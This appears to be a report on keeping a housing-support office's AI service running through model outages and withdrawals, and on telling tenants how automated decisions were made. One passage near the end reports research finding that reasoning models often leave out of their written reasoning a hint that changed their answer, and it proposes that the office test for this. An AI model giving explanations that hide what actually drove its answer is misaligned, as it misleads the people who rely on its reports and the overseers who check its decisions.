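At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from the models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone that evening, but its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed it knew of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness too narrow to justify a recall.

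Customers had no time to prepare. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot suspended Fable 5 the same day and kept the other Claude models. Some companies had to stop using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government on the Sunday, asking it to lift the ban.

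Most organisations probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that few had yet built the models into their products. The case shows how suddenly a model can become unavailable, but it is therefore weak evidence about how well fallbacks work. A housing office that had relied on the model for a year would have opened on Monday without it, not knowing when it would return.

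The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The availability figures don't show the withdrawal of Fable 5. The 90 days to 26 August include the whole withdrawal, but availability of 99.46% over that period allows for less than 12 hours of outage, and Fable 5 was unavailable for over 400. The API was up but no longer offered that model. The office should therefore ask a supplier about the specific model it uses, and should have at least one fallback that would be acceptable for several weeks.

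### Time limits, retries and circuit breakers

Software has to handle the first minute of a failure, because staff will not react in time.

Keeping the service running starts with a time limit on each call to the model. Without one, requests to a stuck model pile up until the office's own software runs out of capacity. If the office's records show that 99% of successful answers arrive within 10 seconds, a 12-second limit would cut off at most 1% of them.

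A failed call may well succeed a moment later, so the software retries it up to twice. It waits one second before the first retry and two before the second, adding a random fraction of a second each time so that thousands of customers do not all retry at the same instant. In the worst case, the tenant waits about 40 seconds. Retries work well against partial failures. At the 30.85% error rate of 16 July, all three attempts would fail only 2.9% of the time (0.3085³), assuming the errors were independent. In a total outage, retries achieve nothing and triple the load on the supplier.

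The software should retry only temporary errors, so it should not retry when the supplier replies that the model no longer exists. A payment request that times out may still have gone through, and retrying it could result in paying twice. To prevent this, the office gives each payment a unique number, and the payment software makes each numbered payment only once, however many times it receives the request.

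When failures continue, a circuit breaker stops the calls. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in *Release It!*, a book that AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends to developers. A breaker has three states, with names borrowed from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed. The settings here are examples for the housing-support office:

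1. **Closed:** calls go to the model as usual, and the software records which requests fail even after their retries. If 10 of the last 20 fail, the breaker opens.
2. **Open:** for 60 seconds, the software makes no calls to the model and sends every request straight to the fallback.
3. **Half-open:** the software sends three test requests. If all three succeed, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again, for two minutes, then four, up to a maximum of ten.

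The office's model receives nine requests a minute, so in a total outage the tenth request arrives a little over a minute after the start and takes up to 40 seconds to fail. After that failure, tenants get the fallback immediately, without waiting for their own requests to fail.

A breaker can easily be too sensitive. If it opened whenever 2 of the last 20 first attempts failed, then at the 1.4% average error rate of 16 July, about 3% of batches of 20 would trigger it by chance. Over four and a half hours, it would open several times and cut off a model that was answering 98.6% of requests. With the 10-in-20 setting, the breaker would have stayed closed and the errors would have been handled by retries.

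The breaker should also count empty and unreadable answers as failures. It should rely on the office's own calls rather than the supplier's status page. Notebookcheck observed that during the outages of 3 September 2026, user complaints rose before the official notices appeared.

### Choosing what happens instead

Once the breaker is open, each request needs a fallback. The right one depends mostly on how soon the tenant needs a result and whether the task involves free text.

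| Fallback | When it suits | What the tenant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for the model | The result can wait a few hours | Speed |
| Second model | The task requires reading or writing free text | Some accuracy, and consistency with earlier answers |
| Fixed rules | The decision depends on a few facts in the records | Help with unusual circumstances; she has to fill in a form |
| Static information | The question is common and the answer is the same for everyone | Advice about her own case |
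| A caseworker | The case is urgent or unusual, or might end in refusal | Time, because eight people cannot replace the model |

Queuing is the cheapest option and keeps the quality of the answer, but catching up takes longer than people expect. On 23 November 2026, all the main Claude models returned errors for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The office receives 540 messages an hour, so if every call had failed, 702 requests would have been waiting. Suppose its contract allows 900 requests an hour. New messages would leave room for only 360 requests an hour from the backlog, which would take almost two more hours to clear. The office should process requests in order of deadline, tell tenants when to expect a reply, and keep each request until it has confirmed the result. During a wider failure on 13 November, Anthropic warned that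 scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that it had skipped some.

Software can use fixed rules to make some payments while the model is unavailable. For example, it could issue a standard payment if the tenant has an account, her rent is due within 14 days, her latest payslip is below the income limit and she has had no payment this month. These rules would not account for another cut in her hours next week, because the payslip doesn't show it. A tenant who doesn't meet all four conditions joins the queue for a caseworker, because the office allows only a person to refuse a payment.

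#### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

Control engineers have a mature method for falling back to fixed rules, the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine because it performs better, although nobody can fully verify it. A monitor watches the state of the machine and switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose purpose-built flight controller has a backup based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

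The office needs both a circuit breaker, which reacts to failed calls, and a check like the Simplex monitor, which reacts to danger in the machine being controlled. Suppose a tenant's rent is due at noon on Friday, a payment takes a day to arrive, and a caseworker needs two hours to decide. The tenant's request must leave the model's queue by 10 am on Thursday, even if the model seems about to recover, because after that a caseworker can't decide in time for the payment to arrive by the deadline.

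Designers of automated vehicles also have to decide what counts as safe when the system cannot carry on. SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A highly automated vehicle has to reach this state without human help.

The safest way to stop depends on the circumstances. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a crash, but she was still underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet.

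When the model is unavailable, it would be dangerous for the office to refuse every pending claim and expensive to pay them all. A reasonable minimal risk condition is one in which no payment is left half-issued, every request is saved, and staff handle the urgent ones. This is safe only for a while, because claimants' rent continues to fall due.

### What a second supplier adds

If a model service is available 99.5% of the time, it is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month (0.005 × 720 hours). If a second supplier had the same availability and its failures were completely independent of the first's, both would be down at once for about 65 seconds a month (0.005 × 0.005 × 720 hours).

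Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's outage time has a shared cause. That alone takes out both for 21.6 minutes, and coincidences among the rest add just under a minute, for a total of about 22 minutes. This is still a tenth of the outage with one supplier, but it is about 20 times the figure for independent failures. In general, if each supplier is down for a fraction u of the time and a share s of that is common to both:

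time both are down = s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

The shared part matters far more than the second supplier's own reliability. The office would not achieve 65 seconds anyway, because its breaker takes longer than that to detect a single outage.

Nobody knows the true value of s, but it is not zero. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for thousands of sites, took down parts of OpenAI's service and many other sites on 18 November 2025. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

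OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected "compute partners". No public information has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, all during the Claude outage. But OpenAI listed ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as affected, not its API, so software that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have worked throughout.

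Customers can rarely tell which suppliers share a data centre. AWS keeps its own groups of data centres independent by giving them separate power and networks and by not changing several at once. An office can do the same with the parts it controls. A second model adds little protection if requests to both models go through one gateway, or if one expired password locks the office out of both.

A second model from the same supplier is easier to set up and covers a different set of failures. It would have been enough on 10 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were overloaded for four minutes, and throughout the June withdrawal. It would have been little use on 23 November. A model on the office's own computers would keep working during a supplier's outage or a loss of internet connection, but its answers would usually be worse.

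Every extra part that a request must pass through lowers availability. If an answer needs the model, a guard model from another company and the rent database, each available 99.5% of the time, all three are up only 98.5% of the time, and the monthly outage grows from 3.6 hours for the model alone to nearly 11. The guard and the database therefore need fallbacks too.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

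Many experienced engineers would object to much of this. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. A 2019 blog post announcing the article traces his argument to a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful".

The main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The company's website had begun to show delivery times for each product, and each web server kept temporary copies of them in a cache to avoid overloading the central database. As a fallback, the server queried the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would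 only have been unable to see delivery times.

Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. Engineers can hardly test a fallback realistically, because they would have to reproduce the chaos that triggers it. It may contain a fault that nobody discovers for years, by which time its authors have forgotten how the fallback works. It also puts a sudden load on other parts of the system just when they are under strain. And if the fallback were more reliable than the normal method, the company should use it all the time. Gabrielson would rather make the main system more robust, or send data in advance to wherever it will be needed.

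DoorDash, the delivery company, views fallbacks more favourably in its engineering guidance. It says they usually give worse performance or quality but work well as a last resort.

A stronger reply is that Amazon owned the database and could improve it, whereas a housing office rents its model. The office could not have kept Fable 5 running in June by improving its own software. Gabrielson also accepts that some services must have a contingency plan, and gives the example of airport staff writing flight times on whiteboards when the screens fail. Rent support is more like the airport than like a page of delivery times, because people still need the service when the technology is down.

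But the 2001 outage is a good warning against sending everything to the caseworkers as a fallback. They are the office's equivalent of the shared database. They already handle evictions, which would get lost among 540 extra cases an hour. The fallback for ordinary requests should therefore protect the caseworkers' time with a fixed limit on how many cases it can pass to them.

Gabrielson advises anyone who cannot avoid a fallback to use it constantly. The office could send 5% of suitable requests, or 27 an hour, to the second model every day. An expired password or a changed format would then show up within minutes rather than during an outage. Gabrielson would call this failover rather than fallback, because both paths are in regular use. A few tenants would get slightly worse answers as a result. Paths that cannot run every day, such as the form with fixed rules, need drills with the model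 switched off. The office can also follow the advice about sending data in advance by having staff write answers to the 50 most common questions and storing them on its own website, so that nothing has to be fetched from a supplier.

The objection is valid for elaborate fallbacks that nobody uses, but it does not justify having no fallbacks. The office should prefer two or three simple ones that it runs often.

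### Testing the substitute's guardrails

The checks around a model are tuned to its particular mistakes, so they may not suit a substitute, even though swapping the models can take a single line of code. If the substitute is more overconfident, the old confidence threshold lets more wrong decisions through without review. The substitute may also phrase refusals in ways the output check doesn't recognise, or fill in required fields in a way the software rejects.

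Limits on actions carry over much better to a replacement model. If the payment software rejects payments above $300 and cannot close a claim, those limits apply whichever model is in use. This is another reason to build the important limits into the software that carries out the actions.

The longer the substitute will run, the more testing it needs. Suppose it gives harmful answers 3% of the time instead of 1%. In a 78-minute outage, it would give about 21 harmful answers rather than 7. The June withdrawal lasted 12 weekdays. Over that time the office would handle almost 52,000 requests, and the substitute would give about 1,550 harmful answers rather than 520.

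Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* told companies to decide for each task whether an alternative was acceptable, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to a weaker model. It advised them to pause any work for which lower quality or changed safety behaviour would be unacceptable, and expected some processes to go back to people. This is sensible, because a supplier that switches models automatically cannot know whether a customer is writing poems or deciding rent claims. The office could let an untested substitute explain published rules, with links, but not decide payments.

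Before approving the substitute for more than that, the office should run it through the complete service with all the guardrails on:

- It repeats the tests for the scope, including the 300 eviction messages, all of which must still reach a person.
- It sets a new hand-off threshold from the substitute's own record on past cases.
- It measures misses and false blocks again for the input and output checks.
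- It searches its software for places that name the old model. Forrester recommends keeping a list of these, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds aliases and routing settings, which can silently point to a suspended model.
- It checks that the law and its own promises to tenants allow the switch.

Switching to a backup model can also change how users' data is handled, which is easy to overlook. When Fable 5 launched in Copilot, Anthropic kept its users' messages for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but kept no messages from users of the other Claude models there. An office that had promised tenants not to let a supplier store their messages could have broken that promise by switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 during an outage, even if every answer was correct.

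## Telling people that a decision was automated

A tenant's screen looks the same whether a person or a model decides her housing-support claim, and it doesn't change when the office swaps one model for another. Unless the office tells her that a model was involved, she has no reason to ask for a person or to point out that the model read an old payslip.

One notice is not enough, because what she can do about the model changes as her claim goes on.

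| Notice | What it lets the tenant do | What it should contain | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | Choose how to apply; decide what to send | What the model decides and what staff decide; which data it uses; how to apply without it | Household members whose payslips the office reads; people who apply on someone's behalf; paper applicants |
| During the interaction | Judge how far to rely on an answer; ask for a person | That she is dealing with software; when a person takes over | Interpreters and relatives; phone callers, who have to hear it |
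| With the decision | Understand the result, correct it or contest it | The result, the model's part in it, the reasons, the data, and how and by when to respond | Her representative; anyone in the household who loses money |

Organisations tend to forget the people in the last column. A tenant who applies on paper may never see the notice on the office's website, even though the model ranks her claim too. Her partner may not know that the office is reading his payslips. The office therefore has to print the pre-application notice on the paper form as well, and contact anyone whose data it gets from somebody else.

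The office should repeat the notice whenever the chat switches between software and a caseworker. A tenant may want to tell a caseworker something she would not type to software, such as violence at home, so she needs to know both when a caseworker takes over and when the software resumes.

### The legal duties in December 2026

Most of these notices are already compulsory somewhere, but no single law requires all of them.

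| Rule | What the organisation must do | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Tell people about automated decisions without being asked | Significant decisions made solely by software | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Give the same information to a person who asks | The same decisions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | AI that converses directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
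| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system | Annex III systems that make decisions or help to make them | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Credit decisions, automated or not | In force |

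Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that the organisation collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere. Both articles, like Article 15, entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The software need not be AI, so a payment that the office's fallback form issues under four fixed rules during an outage is as automated as one that the model issues.

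A decision can fall under these articles even if a caseworker signs it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could well cover a model that drafts refusals for caseworkers who nearly always accept them. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

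Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, not that a decision was automated. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must get this notice from the start of the first interaction, in a clear and accessible form. The duty falls on the system's provider, and an office that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name counts as one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. California also has a disclosure rule for some chatbots.

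The EU does not require disclosure where it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, and judges what is obvious from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A tenant who is frightened of losing her home, or who is reading in her third language, may notice less. Telling her takes only one sentence, so the office should not rely on the exception.

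Article 26(11) will eventually cover a model that ranks claims in the background, which Article 50 does not. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using an Annex III system must inform people even if the system only assists a human decision. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is wider than the GDPR because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

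It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems but did not mention Article 86, so the EU AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stands. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But the rules that classify an Annex III system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an organisation could argue that until then there is no high-risk system to explain. A tenant could reply that Article 86 needs only the list in Annex III, which already exists. The Act does not settle the point, but an office that sends a proper decision letter will comply on either reading.

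In 2025, OMB dropped the general requirement that US federal agencies tell people when AI led to an adverse decision. Credit applicants have more protection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

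A lender must give reasons whether or not it used a model, so it cannot avoid this duty by adding a human signature. But the applicant may not learn that a model was involved. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, she learns that she is dealing with AI but gets no reasons. The office needs to tell people that AI was involved and give them reasons.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

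An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have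 changed the result.

The judges based this standard on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let a person exercise her rights to express her view of an automated decision and to contest it. She can hardly do either without understanding the reasons. They also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the favourable score it had sent her.

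The company had argued that the information was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal one. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

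This is a workable compromise, and a mathematical formula would have helped few people in CK's position. But a customer who understands a simple explanation may not be able to tell whether it matches the company's calculation. CK noticed a mismatch only because the score contradicted the refusal. The expert's list would have allowed a better check, but it would also have revealed far more about the method and possibly about other people.

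The case also shows how long it can take to enforce a legal right to an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell her. A tenant whose rent is due in two weeks needs the explanation in the decision letter. If the office buys its model, the contract has to let it explain the model's results to tenants, because the office is still responsible for explaining its decisions when the supplier wants to keep the model's workings secret.

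### A poor decision letter and a good one

Suppose the tenant whose employer cut her hours applies for a short-term payment, and the office turns her down. A poor letter might read:

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced systems have assessed your circumstances, and you do not meet the criteria for a short-term payment at this time. We consider many factors. We may use AI to process applications. For more information, please visit our website.

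A better one would be longer, but she could act on it:

> 2 November 2026
>
> We have decided not to give you a short-term payment towards your November rent. Software read your application, rent account and payslip, and suggested this result. Ana Ruiz, a caseworker, then checked the same records and made the decision. Your payslip of 15 October shows an income of $2,550 for the month, and you need a monthly income below $2,400 to qualify. Nothing else in your application counted against you. You told us that your employer has since cut your hours, but we have no record of your new pay. If it is below $2,400 a month, you will probably qualify. You can send us a newer payslip, or a note from your employer that gives your new hours and pay, by replying to this letter, uploading the document or bringing it to our office. We also used your rent account, which shows that your rent is due on 16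 November and that you have had no payment from us this month. If any of this is wrong, please let us know. To speak to a caseworker, you can call 555-0142 between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays, and a person will answer. You have until 30 November to ask a different caseworker to review this decision. If you contact us by 9 November, we will reply before your rent is due.

The sentence on new pay is the most useful part, because the tenant learns from it that the decision rests on an out-of-date fact and that one document would probably change it. The poor letter refers to "many factors" instead, so she could send six documents without including the right one. The phrase "may use AI" is almost as unhelpful, because it would be equally true of every tenant's letter and gives her no information about her own case.

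The sentence about Ana Ruiz has to be true. If she approved the draft in ten seconds without opening the payslip, the office would be telling the tenant that a person had examined her case when nobody had. The office should include the sentence only if its records show that the caseworker opened the documents. Knowing this also gives caseworkers a reason to read the file.

When the model pays a claim by itself, the letter should read "Software made this decision. No caseworker has looked at it." Tenants who get a payment need the reasons too. If a tenant sees that the office used last year's rent, she can report it before she spends money the office may ask her to return, or while she can still claim the rest of what she is owed.

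### Giving the real reason

A plausible reason that did not determine the decision can do more harm than no reason. Suppose the model marked the tenant's claim for refusal because of her income, but the letter cited a missing tenancy agreement. She would spend a week getting the agreement from her landlord, send it in and receive a second refusal. She would also lose the chance to contest the real reason, which might be wrong.

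The office can test its reasons by changing the fact in each one and running the claim again. If the letter gives an income of $2,550 as the reason for a refusal, staff change only that figure, to $2,350. The result should change to a payment. If it doesn't, the reason is false or incomplete.

Refusal letters often give an incomplete reason when two facts would each lead to a refusal. For example, a tenant whose income is too high and who has already had a payment this month would still be ineligible if her income were lower. The letter has to give both reasons, because otherwise she will fix one problem and run into the other. If several changes could alter the decision, the letter should start with those she can make or prove. Telling her, even accurately, that she would have qualified at a different age doesn't help her qualify, though it may be good evidence of discrimination.

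When a decision follows written rules, ordinary software can record which rule the claim failed and insert a standard sentence into the letter. This is much more reliable than asking a language model to explain the decision, because the model can easily write a fluent reason for any result, and that reason is more generated text rather than a record of how the result was calculated.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025. They added hints to questions and, where a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the office can run a similar test on the model it uses. It could add a note to a hundred old files saying that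 an earlier caseworker "leaned towards refusal", then count how often the result changes and, in those cases, how often the model's explanation mentions the note.

The model can still turn the recorded reason into plain English or another language, provided software checks the amounts, dates and rule numbers in the letter against the case file before the letter goes out.

### Whether notices reach people

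Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must publish the results of an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice covers the employer's use of the tool, the characteristics the tool evaluates, the type and source of the data, how long the employer keeps the data, and how to ask for an alternative process.

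Candidates have had trouble finding these audit reports and notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Gerchick et al. (2025) later tried to collect every audit made public by early November 2024, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

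These figures probably understate how many employers gave notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email or post, and the sample favoured employers that hire Cornell University graduates. But the students were trained, and they still found the search frustrating. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports, partly because the researchers had told them to record anything plausible. An ordinary applicant would have even less idea of what to look for. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data used, and none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

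Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same tool and only one has to give notice, depending on how each describes its process. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. A missing notice may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

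Candidates who do find a notice can ask for an alternative process, but the employer has to provide one only where another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

Enforcement relied on complaints, and people who have received no notice do not know they have anything to complain about. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for the two years to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called its enforcement "ineffective". When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

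The department accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to expect tougher enforcement, including of rules on algorithmic decisions, but this forecast is not evidence that more candidates are getting notices.

Local Law 144 shows that a notice requirement can fail even when its contents are reasonable. The housing-support office can avoid the worst problem by stating in every decision letter whether software was involved, including "No software recommended or made this decision" where that is true. A letter without a statement is then a mistake that a tenant, an adviser or an auditor can spot without knowing how the office works. The office should also phone its own helpline as a tenant would, because staff who do not recognise a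 question about automated decisions will send the caller elsewhere.

### Understanding, trust and disclosing less

People who read a notice may still not benefit from it. *Null Compliance* reviews earlier research and concludes that disclosure helps only some people in some circumstances and can backfire. For example, researchers found that equal opportunity statements could reduce applications from minority job seekers, the people they were supposed to encourage.

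More detail does not necessarily help people catch mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A tenant will probably look more carefully at her own income than the participants did at strangers' apartments, but the result still supports a short letter with one decisive figure over a full description of the model.

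The office can check whether people understand its letter by showing it to 20 people who have never seen it and asking them what the office decided, why, what they could do about it, and by when. If five of them think the deadline is the day the rent is due, the office should rewrite the paragraph about the deadline before sending the letter.

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust in an organisation. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma*, published in 2025. Participants judged people and organisations in a range of jobs, including professors, analysts and investment funds, and had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

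An organisation could take this as a reason to keep quiet, and a rule like Local Law 144 would give it others. *Null Compliance* points out that a published audit showing bias could help someone sue the employer, and auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. If staying silent is less risky than disclosing, organisations that disclose are at a disadvantage, especially when their competitors don't. This is an argument for checking that everyone discloses.

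The finding that disclosure lowers trust is a weak argument for telling tenants less. If a tenant trusts a chatbot because she thinks it is a caseworker, her trust rests on a mistake. If she learns the truth and rings to check a deadline, she is better off for trusting it less. The office is also unlikely to keep the chatbot secret for long, since an outage, a journalist or a GDPR request could reveal it, and the experiments suggest that being exposed would reduce trust more than disclosing would. *The Transparency Dilemma* mostly concerns people who use AI in their own work, so the effect may be smaller or larger when a public office uses a model to decide who gets money.

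A tenant who reads that software will judge her claim may conclude that she has no chance and give up. She would then lose help she was entitled to, and the office would have no refusal to review. The office should take this risk seriously and change how it words the notice. If it really does keep refusals for people, "Software will check your documents. Only a person can refuse your claim" is as honest as "AI will process your application" and much less likely to put her off.

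The office can find out by giving the two versions to tenants at random and counting completed applications. Its model handles 4,320 requests in an eight-hour day, so two days of requests would provide 4,320 tenants for each version. With groups of that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.7 percentage points, so if 80% complete the application with one version and 77% with the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The office should also compare the results by language and age, because a notice that makes no difference on average may still deter the tenants who find the form hardest.

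## Designing a route that does not depend on the model

The decision letter gives the tenant a phone number and promises that a person will answer. The call brings her no closer to a decision if the caseworker can see only the model's result or has to send her back to the website to prove who she is.

### Three ways to leave

A tenant may opt out before she starts because she distrusts software, can't use the website or prefers to talk. The office then has almost nothing to carry over, but it has to offer the choice before the first question and keep her application away from any use of the model, including in the software that ranks claims.

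A claimant may also leave the chat midway, usually because it has misinterpreted her answers or keeps asking for a document she doesn't have. By then she has typed out her situation, uploaded a payslip and perhaps received a wrong answer. The office has to pass all of this to a caseworker and stop the model from processing the claim, or she could get two payments or two conflicting letters.

Finally, the service may transfer her to a person without her asking, because the model is down, a guardrail has blocked her twice or her message mentions an eviction. She may not notice the change, so the office has to tell her that a person now has her case and when to expect a reply.

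The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights says people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in the context. It attaches no such condition to human help after a failure, an error or an objection, although the amount of help should be proportionate to the stakes. This distinction seems right. A shop need not print a catalogue for customers who dislike its search engine, but it should give a customer with a wrong bill someone to call. An office whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent should offer both an opt-out and human help in all these cases.

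### The Blueprint as a specification

The Blueprint was never binding, but it is a good starting point for a design because it lists qualities that an office can measure. The requirements in the last column are invented.

| Quality | What the Blueprint asks for | Requirement for the housing-support office |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | People can find and use the route, especially those who struggle with the automated system | Of 20 tenants who recently gave up on the chat, at least 19 reach a person without help |
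| Convenient | The route is not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated one | Nobody has to answer a question or send a document twice; the median tenant spends at most ten minutes more than online |
| Equitable | Outcomes are fair compared with the automated system's, and underserved communities have equal access | Each month, caseworkers who don't know the route decide 100 files from each route again; over a quarter, the shares they correct differ by at most 3 percentage points |
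| Timely | Help comes soon enough for the matter, and immediately where time is critical | 95% of callers reach a person within 15 minutes and nobody waits more than 45; anyone who applies three working days before the rent is due gets a decision at least one working day before |
| Effective | A new decision takes effect everywhere and reverses the consequences of the old one | In all of 50 sampled corrections, the payment, the rent account and any message to the landlord are right by the end of the next working day |
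| Maintained | The route lasts as long as the automated system | Staff run the route every working day, including two hours a month with the model switched off |

The Blueprint points out that tenants who gave up on the chat may be the people who most need human help, so the accessibility test uses them. A route that only 80% of these tenants could use would pass about 7% of the time, so the test is reasonably strict for its size.

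In the equity test, someone decides the same files again, which separates the difficulty of the cases from the quality of the decisions. This takes more work than comparing approval rates between routes, but that comparison would be misleading. Tenants who phone may have more complicated cases, so a lower approval rate for them could be entirely correct.

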